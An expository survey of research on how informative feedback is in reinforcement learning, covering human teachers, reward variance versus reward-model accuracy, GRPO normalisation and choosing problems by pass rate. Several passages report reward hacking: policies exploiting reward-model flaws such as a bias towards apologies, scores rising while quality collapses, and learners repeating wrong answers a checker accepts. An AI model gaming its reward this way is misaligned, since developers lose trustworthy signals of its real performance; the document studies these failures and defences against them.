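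A later experiment complicates this conclusion. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog started next to the door but had to learn to walk towards it from every tile, so the teacher first had to teach it to walk away from the door and then undo that lesson. An optimal teacher needed 11 steps on average, and Chuang and colleagues prove that this number is the same for every learner in the family they studied.

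Human teachers did worse. They successfully taught 47–51% of the dogs that ignored future reward, but only 22–25% of those with a discount of 0.9. When they succeeded, they took more than 20 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues suggest that people assume a short-sighted learner that reacts strongly to the latest response, which fits the earlier results on loops. However, people taught only 26–33% of the message-reading dogs, even though this kind had done very well in the earlier experiments.

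A likely explanation is that these dogs held on to old feedback for too long. One version added up all the feedback it had received for a move, and the other took the average. The averaging version also ignored future reward, and differed from the most teachable dogs only in how quickly new feedback replaced old. That difference would matter a great deal in a task where the teacher has to undo its own first lesson, because reading praise as a message doesn't help much if the learner can't detect that the message has changed.

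### Feedback that changes with the learner

The gradual decline in praise suggests that people judge a move partly by what the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that human feedback does depend on the learner's current policy. People may praise a beginner for a step but give an expert no feedback for it. This makes the feedback more like an advantage than a fixed reward, because an action stops being better than average once the learner always takes it. The paper's learning algorithm therefore uses each response to make the last action more or less likely, rather than treating praise as a reward to accumulate.

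Teachers also change the kind of feedback they give. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game. The learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes whose values only the teacher could see, and the teacher then commented by chat. Over ten rounds, the teachers sent 1,040 messages. Some were evaluative ("Not a good move"), others were descriptive ("I think Yellow is bad"), and a few were imperative and named a better choice.

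Teachers began with more descriptive comments and moved to evaluative ones as the learners' scores improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers shifted back towards descriptive comments. This order makes sense because a beginner who hears "not a good move" can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the location was wrong, while a learner that already knows most of the rules may only need to hear that it is on the right track.

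Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners that used such comments to infer what the teacher valued. The learners treated "good job" as evidence about everything they had just collected, and "yellow is bad" as evidence about yellow alone. All three improved with live human feedback. The best one also drew conclusions from what teachers left unsaid, and came close to human performance even though the human learners could see their scores.

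### Measuring how informative a reward is

A program can't adapt its feedback by intuition, as human teachers do, so it needs a measure of how informative the feedback is. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) defines the informativeness of a reward by how well the learner performs after one update with it. The teacher knows the true reward and has a target policy, usually close to the best one. In principle, it could try each candidate reward on a copy of the learner, but this would take a lot of computation and require the learner's exact training algorithm.

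Devidze and colleagues therefore derive an approximation. They start from a simple policy gradient learner, and in practice use a form that looks only one step ahead. It is an average over the states and actions that the learner currently visits, and each term is a product of four factors:

how often the target policy visits the state
× the learner's probability of taking the action
× (the action's advantage − the learner's average advantage there)
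× (the action's designed reward − the learner's average designed reward there)

The advantages are those of the target policy under the true reward. The score is high when the designed reward favours actions that are better than the learner's usual choice, in states that matter for the task. It also rises with the margin between the rewards, so the teacher needs a limit on their size.

The same reward can have very different scores for different learners. Suppose a state has a good action and a bad one whose advantage is lower by 1, and the designed reward is 1 for the good action only. If the learner picks the good action with probability p, the score, ignoring visit frequencies, is 2p²(1 − p)². The score is 0.125 for a learner that picks the good action half the time, 0.016 for one that picks it one time in ten, and 0.0002 for one that already picks it 99 times in 100. It is zero for a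 learner that never tries the good action, because that learner would never receive the reward.

Devidze and colleagues use this measure in a loop. In each round, the teacher looks at the learner's current policy and chooses the permitted reward with the highest score. The learner then updates its policy with that reward.

Two constraints limit the teacher's choice. One keeps the target policy optimal by requiring that every action that falls short of the target policy under the true reward fall short by at least as much under the designed reward. Potential-based shaping always satisfies this constraint because it doesn't change the shortfalls. The reward of 1 for each step forward in the three-step example violates it. One step from the goal, finishing is worth 3, but stepping back once and then walking straight to the goal is worth 3.33.

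The other constraint keeps the reward simple enough for a person to interpret. In one test environment, for example, the teacher had to use the same reward for a given action throughout a three-by-three block of cells.

Devidze and colleagues prove that the loop can converge quickly in a simplified setting where the learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and the teacher can choose any rewards up to a maximum size. The number of rounds needed to reach a policy that follows the target's advantages then grows only with the number of actions, not the number of states.

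They tested the full method on two navigation tasks. The learner had to cross a grid of four rooms in one, and pick up a key on a line before going to the goal in the other. The true reward was 10 for completing the task and zero otherwise. In both tasks, learning was significantly faster with the adaptive rewards than with the true reward alone, a reward that only had to satisfy the constraints, or an earlier design that was informative but did not adapt to the learner. The gap was larger for a group of learners with different bad habits, such as often taking a wrong turn at the doorways between rooms. This is good evidence for adapting to the learner, because a fixed reward can't target each learner's mistakes.

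The tasks were small, however, and the teacher already had an optimal policy. Devidze and colleagues warn that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable, and they updated it less often than the policy. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), also develops a method for cases without such a teacher. The learner designs its own shaping rewards as it trains, and gets bonuses for exploring.

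## Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Devidze and colleagues' measure of informativeness needs a target policy, which developers of language models don't have. They do have reward models, which they usually judge by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the outcome of training, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this is because a reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers that the particular policy being trained is likely to write.

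They measure this separation by reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt. It can also be written in terms of margins:

reward variance = ½ × average of (score of y − score of y′)²

Here y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. Expanding the square gives twice the mean squared score minus twice the square of the mean score, which is twice the variance. Variance depends on the size of each difference, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce that pair, whereas accuracy depends only on the sign. A wide margin between two answers that the policy almost never writes therefore adds almost nothing to the variance.

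### Four outputs and two reward models

Suppose a learner can give four outputs to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Output | Learner's probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-worst | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second-best | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.005 | 1 | 0.6 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Model B places the second-worst output above both of the better ones, so it ranks only four pairs correctly and its accuracy is 67%. But the reward variance is about 0.006 under A and 0.25 under B. About 99% of B's variance comes from the two worst outputs. Pairs of these two make up almost half of all the pairs the learner would draw, and B scores them 1 apart while A scores them only 0.01 apart. A's wide margins all involve outputs that appear in one attempt out of a hundred.

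Suppose also that A's scores are exactly the true reward, that each output has its own adjustable parameter, and that training follows the exact policy gradient. At first, B raises the true reward about 18 times as fast as A. The learner's expected true reward starts at 0.0124 and climbs to about 0.014 under B, and A takes roughly seven times as long to reach that level. But B gives its highest score to the second-worst output, so the learner settles on that output and stops producing the two good ones. The learner's expected true reward then falls towards 0.01, below its starting value. A learner trained on A keeps improving and ends up producing the best output.

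### How variance limits the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, for the policy at the start of training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score, but it is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The bound's constant also shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, so for long answers the bound may be far below the actual training time.

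The proof relies on the softmax function, which language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities. Under softmax, how much training changes an output's score depends on the output's probability multiplied by its advantage. When the reward variance is low, common outputs have advantages near zero and any output with a large advantage is rare, so the whole gradient is small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient changes, are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The parameters therefore barely move for a long time, and no reward, whatever it measures, can rise much during that time.

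A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly, if it ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. For the same starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that is almost completely inaccurate but teaches quickly. It gives one good output a score of 1 and ranks all the others in reverse order, well below it. The policy soon settles on the good output if it already produces that output occasionally, because the time required is inversely proportional to the output's initial probability. A more general version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, so the result is not an argument against accuracy.

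The best reward model also depends on the learner. If a learner produced each of the two best outputs in the table half the time, the variance would be 0.0625 under A and 0.0025 under B, so A would now be more informative. Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even between learners that start with the same expected true reward.

All these results assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The constructions of reward models that teach quickly also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every complete output. A language model shares its parameters across outputs, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of many others. Margins matter only because training follows a gradient. In best-of-N sampling, which uses the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of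 N answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. Real human judgements would have been expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its rankings. The five differed in the share of training prompts, from 0% to 100%, that came with answers written by the policy. The remaining prompts came with answers from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate but faint reward model by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale. The table shows three of the five trained models alongside the true reward and its faint version.

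| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, faint on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

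The policy learned through RLOO, which compares each answer with the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The faint reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. More surprisingly, training with a learned reward model worked better than training with the true reward for roughly the first two epochs, or about one pass through the prompts. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and could decline.

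The faint model is artificial, because shrinking the scores a thousandfold almost removes half the prompts from training. The comparison with the unaltered true reward is better evidence, since its low variance was not deliberate.

After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But these figures come from only a handful of reward models, and in four variations of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance predicted gains in the reward model's own score much more reliably, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across all five experiments.

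In another set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several policies of up to about 3 billion parameters with four public reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. For one version of Llama-3.2-1B, it was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which raised the true reward by 0.320. Two other reward models raised it by only about 0.28, even though they score far higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark (about 88 and 91, against 74.5).

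High variance was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward under RLOO. When it was used to train the same Llama model, the RM-Gemma-2B score rose by 0.898 and the true reward by 0.274. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers.

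### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, which cancels any overall scaling. In principle, this would undo the thousandfold shrinking in the faint reward model, so that particular failure should disappear.

The division also changes the four-output example. A group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing only the two worst outputs. Both reward models rank the second-worst above the worst, so after the division they produce identical advantages. Training with A is therefore nearly as fast as with B at first, and it avoids B's flaw. In the remaining groups, the rare good output dominates under A. If one of the eight answers is the best output, its advantage is about 2.6, and the difference between the advantages of the two worst outputs shrinks to about 0.03. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via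 Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses this effect as a weakness, because one badly wrong score can erase the contrast among all the other answers.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't entirely remove the influence of variance. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to the variance without it. An evenly split group therefore still produces a larger update than a lopsided one, which is one reason to choose problems by their pass rate.

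Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models with GRPO. Pythia-1B now improved most with the lowest-variance reward model, which raised the true reward by 0.131, compared with 0.080 for the highest-variance model. For one version of Llama-3.2-1B, the results for the four reward models were too close to separate. Training with the highest-variance model still produced the largest gains in that model's own score. This may be partly because a reward model that spreads its scores widely also registers a larger gain for the same improvement. Razin and colleagues sampled only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, standard GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the size of the difference has no effect.

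This division amplifies small scoring errors. If a reward model scores two equally good answers at 0.500 and 0.501, the division makes that accidental gap affect training as much as a large one would. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate on a general benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

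Small shaping rewards can also have a large effect on training. If every attempt in a group fails at the task, a minor bonus may be the only reward that differs between attempts, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards then gives it full weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the coefficient meant to keep the bonus small cancels out in such groups, and reports that agents trained with bonuses for accurate predictions collapsed.

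There are also reasons to keep the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing adapts the step size to each prompt, with smaller steps where the gradient changes quickly, and proves that this speeds up learning under certain conditions. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format, and found that 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division, compared with none without it.

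### Widening the gaps

If low variance slows learning, widening the gaps between scores might help. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the variance 100 times larger but also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few answers. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such scaling did not change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between scores, but did not test this.

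In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead change the spacing of the scores. Their method maximizes the variance within a group without changing the mean or reversing the order of any two answers. They prove that the solution has at most three distinct scores: the highest allowed, the lowest allowed and one in between. In tests on a Pythia model with two reward models, this raised the true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, faster than ordinary GRPO did. Since their GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the benefit presumably came from the new spacing rather than the larger scale.

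However, the method can't do much for model A. If scores must stay between 0 and 1, the highest variance that keeps A's order and mean is about 0.01, because the second-worst output is so common that raising its score much would raise the mean. The method also relies entirely on the reward model's ranking, so with a model like B it would push the learner towards the second-worst output at least as strongly as before.

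### When the score rises and quality falls

The rise and fall of the true reward under B is a small case of overoptimization, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after true performance starts to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard way to study it in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxies on its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the problem persisted in those experiments, although larger proxies and more training data reduced it.

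*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy could then exploit. A wide margin in favour of apologies would make this error more informative, but only in the sense that the policy would learn it sooner.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe example with Gemma2-2B and a reward model that was about 70% accurate. The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict future reward. The reward model's score kept rising while answer quality collapsed. After one epoch, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's in only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length.

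### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues limit how much the policy can gain from a very high score. They compare each answer with a reference answer written by the starting model and apply the usual RLHF preference formula to the difference between the two scores. The training reward is then the probability, according to the reward model, that the new answer is better than the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 3 points above the reference increases the training reward by 0.45, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and gains little from extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. This deliberately reduces reward variance among high-scoring answers, which slows learning somewhat but protects against gaming.

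With this reward, the length-adjusted win rate after one epoch was 70.8%. Rescaling scores between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, and averaging the weights of several reward models gave 60.7%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean left the win rate at zero, possibly because the running mean rises as the policy exploits the reward, which also raises the upper clipping limit.

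The bounded reward also prevented collapses in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but it mattered less for Qwen3-4B-Base, which improved steadily with or without it. It did little to raise the quality of the best checkpoint, and mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell. Fu and colleagues tested only conversational data. They checked the judge on 200 comparisons, where two of the authors preferred the trained policy 70% and 71.5% of the time and the judge preferred it 68.5% of the time.

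The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no second network for large rewards to destabilize. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may weaken the bound. If every answer in a group earns between 0.995 and 0.999, the policy should have almost nothing left to gain, but GRPO scales those differences back up to full size.

Bounds also don't change the reward model's ranking, so they can slow the pursuit of a false preference but can't correct the preference. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to remove the error by splitting the reward into a clean part and a part associated with gaming, then ignoring or penalizing the gaming part. This depends on identifying the right features, and a mistake could remove useful contrast along with the flaw.

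## Choosing problems at the learner's current level

If a learner always solves or always fails a problem, even a perfect checker gives every attempt the same grade, so the learner has no contrast to learn from. Developers can therefore make feedback more informative by changing which problems the learner attempts, without changing the reward.

An early form of this idea is curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced under that name in 2009. A curriculum presents training examples in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur of when such ordering helps as evidence that no particular curriculum reliably beats random order. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, difficulty also matters because the learner's own attempts determine whether a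 problem produces any signal.

### The score p(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the learner solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate. The mean reward is then p. Correct attempts lie 1 − p above the mean and wrong ones lie p below it, so the reward variance is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Researchers call this quantity learnability. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and is zero when p is 0 or 1.

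*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that one small policy gradient update can improve the policy by at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the policy. This is an upper limit, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large improvement. For RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the measured correlation between learnability and the squared size of the gradient was 0.43 on competition mathematics and only 0.15 on grade-school problems.

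Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive an exact expression for GRPO with division by the standard deviation:

gradient = √(p(1 − p)) × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

An answer's direction is the parameter change that would make that answer more likely. Learnability reflects only the square root. The term in brackets depends on what the correct answers share that the wrong ones lack, and a pass rate gives no information about that.

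Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give another argument for the same score. They measure the distance from the starting policy to the policy that is best when drifting from the start is penalized with strength β, and state that this distance is at least p(1 − p) / (2β²). That inequality doesn't always hold. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the distance is about 4.3, but the formula gives 12.5. The formula is still a good approximation when the penalty is strong, and the distance is always zero when p is 0 or 1. A starting policy that never solves a problem already counts as the best available, because none of the answers it can produce is better than the others.

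In practice, the learner makes only a few attempts at each problem. With G attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

GRPO makes no update from such a group. The table shows how often this happens.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Groups of 8 that agree | Groups of 16 that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.19 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
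| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help in the middle of the table but do little for the last row, even though they double the compute. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a pass rate of 0.5 also gives the most pairs of one success and one failure. A group of eight has 16 such pairs when split evenly and 7 when split seven to one.

The score is the same for pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95, although the learner has much more left to gain from the harder problem. Some developers have favoured harder problems for this reason. According to Foster and colleagues, Kimi 1.5's developers sampled problems in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the pass rate.

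### Estimating a pass rate that keeps changing

Measured pass rates go out of date as the learner improves. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked pass rates on 1,495 grade-school mathematics problems while training a small Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 32 answers to each problem at every checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625 at the start, only 56 were in that range at the end.

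Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse. Much of this could be sampling error, because they counted any swing in pass rate larger than about 0.125. Two estimates from 32 answers each typically differ by that much even when the true pass rate stays at 0.5. When they required swings of 0.25, the share fell to 5%.

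Bae and colleagues re-estimate pass rates at every training step. The learner makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training software keeps the problem only if its pass rate falls within a chosen range. The software keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of 16. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems kept | Average score |
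|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those that always failed | 24.9 |
| All except those that always succeeded | 24.2 |
| Pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

Filtering out both the easiest and the hardest problems helped, but filtering out only one of these groups was worse than no filter. Learnability doesn't explain this, since problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong should contribute nothing to training, whether or not they are filtered out. The rewards for format and language that Bae and colleagues added may have played a part, because they can differ between attempts that are all wrong. The result could also be due to chance, since scores on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, moved in steps of about 3.3 points, and each step changed the average by 0.7.

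In a second test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. Bae and colleagues also tried estimating difficulty only once, before training. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this gave averages between 26.3 and 28.4, compared with 29.8 for the same band with fresh estimates.

### What sampling costs

A filter that measures pass rates has to generate attempts that it then discards. When Bae and colleagues kept only problems with pass rates from 0.4 to 0.6, their learner exceeded plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the updates. But filling each batch took so many extra attempts that such a narrow band could make training take longer overall.

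Foster and colleagues' method, LILO, does a fixed amount of extra sampling at each training step. It draws four times as many problems as it needs, samples eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. They tested it with three training algorithms on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. LILO matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

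In one setup with PPO, making four times as many attempts increased sampling time from 20 to 80 seconds per step, but the update took 200 seconds either way, so each step took 27% longer. Since LILO needed 2.5 times fewer steps on the harder problems, it would still have halved the total training time. Where sampling takes up most of the time, the same method could easily make training slower. Foster and colleagues also designed a version that uses fewer attempts by making two at every problem and the rest only at the promising ones. It selected batches with nearly the same learnability, using no more attempts than random selection.

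The supply of suitable problems can also run out. When the learner's training accuracy on grade-school problems approached 95%, Foster and colleagues had to double the pool to find enough suitable ones. Test accuracy was still below 60%, and LILO did not narrow the gap between the two. In another experiment, they started with a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. LILO found plenty of problems with high learnability, but training on them barely improved the model.

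*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reuses problems to recover some of the computation. After a short warm-up, it keeps a problem if between 5 and 11 of its 16 attempts succeed, and fills the gaps in the batch with stored earlier problems that met this threshold. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 49.4 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for GRPO. DAPO, which removes only problems whose attempts all succeed or all fail and makes several other changes to GRPO, averaged 40.6.

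*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that selecting problems before sampling attempts can save computation that would already have been used if they were selected afterwards. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, sampling in stages and giving further attempts only to the problems whose rewards have varied most so far. In mathematics, this reduced the number of attempts needed to match GRPO by a factor of up to 2.3.

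Goldilocks RL chooses problems without first having the learner attempt them. A small language model, the selector, takes eight candidate problems and predicts the standard deviation of the learner's reward on each. The learner usually gets the problem with the highest prediction, but one time in five it gets a random one, so that errors in the selector's predictions can come to light. The selector then trains on the learner's recent results. It can make predictions for problems the learner has never seen, which matters in a collection of more than 3 million.

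Mahrooghi and colleagues compared Goldilocks with plain GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), which predicts the pass rate for each problem and picks problems whose predicted rate is near a target. They gave every method eight processors, and methods with a selector used one of the eight to run it.

| Learner | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
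| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

PCL did worse than random selection for four of the five learners, although it is designed to choose the same kind of problem as Goldilocks. In the run that Mahrooghi and colleagues examined, PCL kept the average reward close to 0.5 but produced more groups that agreed than Goldilocks did. This could happen when the predictor can't distinguish problems the learner will always solve from problems it will never solve. Its best estimate of the pass rate is then 0.5, which looks ideal, while its best estimate of the standard deviation is zero, which is right in both cases.

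Goldilocks' advantage over GRPO persisted across four repetitions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a smaller collection of about 50,000 problems, the advantage was as little as 0.3 points for one learner, and a simpler method that stored past results on each problem outperformed Goldilocks for Qwen2.5-7B.

### When harder problems help

Training only on problems with a pass rate near 0.5, which should give the most signal, barely changed accuracy when Li and colleagues tested it on grade-school mathematics. They trained one learner only on problems where three to five of eight current attempts succeeded. Across three random seeds, its best test accuracy averaged 64.5%, compared with 64.4% for plain GRPO. With only eight attempts, this filter also rejects 29% of the problems whose true pass rate is exactly 0.5.

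Another learner started with easier problems and moved to a harder band whenever its progress stalled. Its accuracy reached 65.9% in the band with two to four successes out of eight, then fell to about 64% after 100 more updates in the next band, with one to three successes. The pattern was the same for all three seeds. This suggests that a learner doesn't necessarily learn the most from the problems with the most signal per update, but the experiment covered only one model and one set of problems.

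A fixed order from easy to hard did nearly as well, at 65.2%, even though its difficulty estimates had gone out of date. Late in training, the learner solved the scheduled problems 56% of the time, compared with an expected pass rate of 40%.

Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They generated arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of reasoning steps. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels in various orders, with the same number of updates each time, and then tested them on harder levels. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama3.2-1B scored 3% before training, 27% after training with uniform sampling, and 28% after training with an easy-to-hard curriculum. Ordering gave no consistent advantage in supervised training on written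 solutions either.

These curricula followed a fixed scale of difficulty, so the result isn't direct evidence against filters that track the learner's current level. Uniform sampling also mixed all the training levels, so the learner probably always had some problems it could partly solve.

Theory suggests that a curriculum matters most when the learner rarely solves the full problem. According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), the amount of training needed grows with the rarity of correct solutions if the model trains directly on the full problem, but only linearly with the number of stages if it trains in stages. For example, a learner that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If it can master one step before adding the next, it starts every stage with a pass rate of 0.5.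 In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing training problems based on the model's own performance can help without any assumption about how difficult the problems are. In supervised training, this can exponentially reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

### Guesses that look like learning

A learner that guesses the answer to a true-or-false question has a pass rate of 0.5 and therefore the highest possible learnability. Guessing among four options still gives 75% of the maximum. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a question about how a coin has just landed, but they did not test it.

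The square root in the expression for the GRPO gradient is at its largest, but the reasoning before a lucky guess is no better on average than the reasoning before an unlucky one. Apart from the final word, the two average directions are therefore the same, and the bracket is close to zero. In a real group of eight, the directions will differ by chance, and the update will probably reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. If the question comes up repeatedly, the learner may memorize "true" without learning why. The experiments on filtering mostly used mathematics problems with answers that are hard to guess, so we can't tell from them how much damage this would do.

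### Noise from the checker

An unreliable checker creates variance of its own. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize its reliability in one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The pass rate that the developer observes is then

observed pass rate = share of wrong answers accepted + J × p

A checker's J is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it flips a coin. With a coin-flipping checker, every problem has an observed pass rate of 0.5, whatever the learner writes. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the observed reward. When J is 0, the average gap is also 0, and any differences in advantage between correct and wrong answers are noise.

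They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 |
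| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −12.6 |

The coin-flip checker produced the maximum reward variance on every problem but almost no learning. With a slightly negative J, the learner lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues argue that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that noise only slows learning. Their runs were too short to confirm this, since the learners with noisy checkers were still well behind at the end.

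Rad and colleagues did not combine noise with a difficulty filter, but a calculation shows that a noisy checker could make such a filter keep mostly problems the learner never solves. Suppose a learner solves each of 100 problems half the time and never solves another 900, and the checker randomly accepts one in five wrong answers. The filter drops any problem whose eight attempts are all accepted or all rejected. With a perfect checker, it would keep about 99 problems, all of them useful. With the noisy checker, it would keep about 850, including 750 the learner never solved. Keeping only problems with three to five accepted answers would leave about 245, and the learner never solved roughly three-quarters of those.

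Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but if the checker always accepts the same wrong answer to a problem, the learner can find that answer and repeat it. The problem would look most learnable when the learner gives that wrong answer about half the time, so the filter would help the learner exploit the checker faster.

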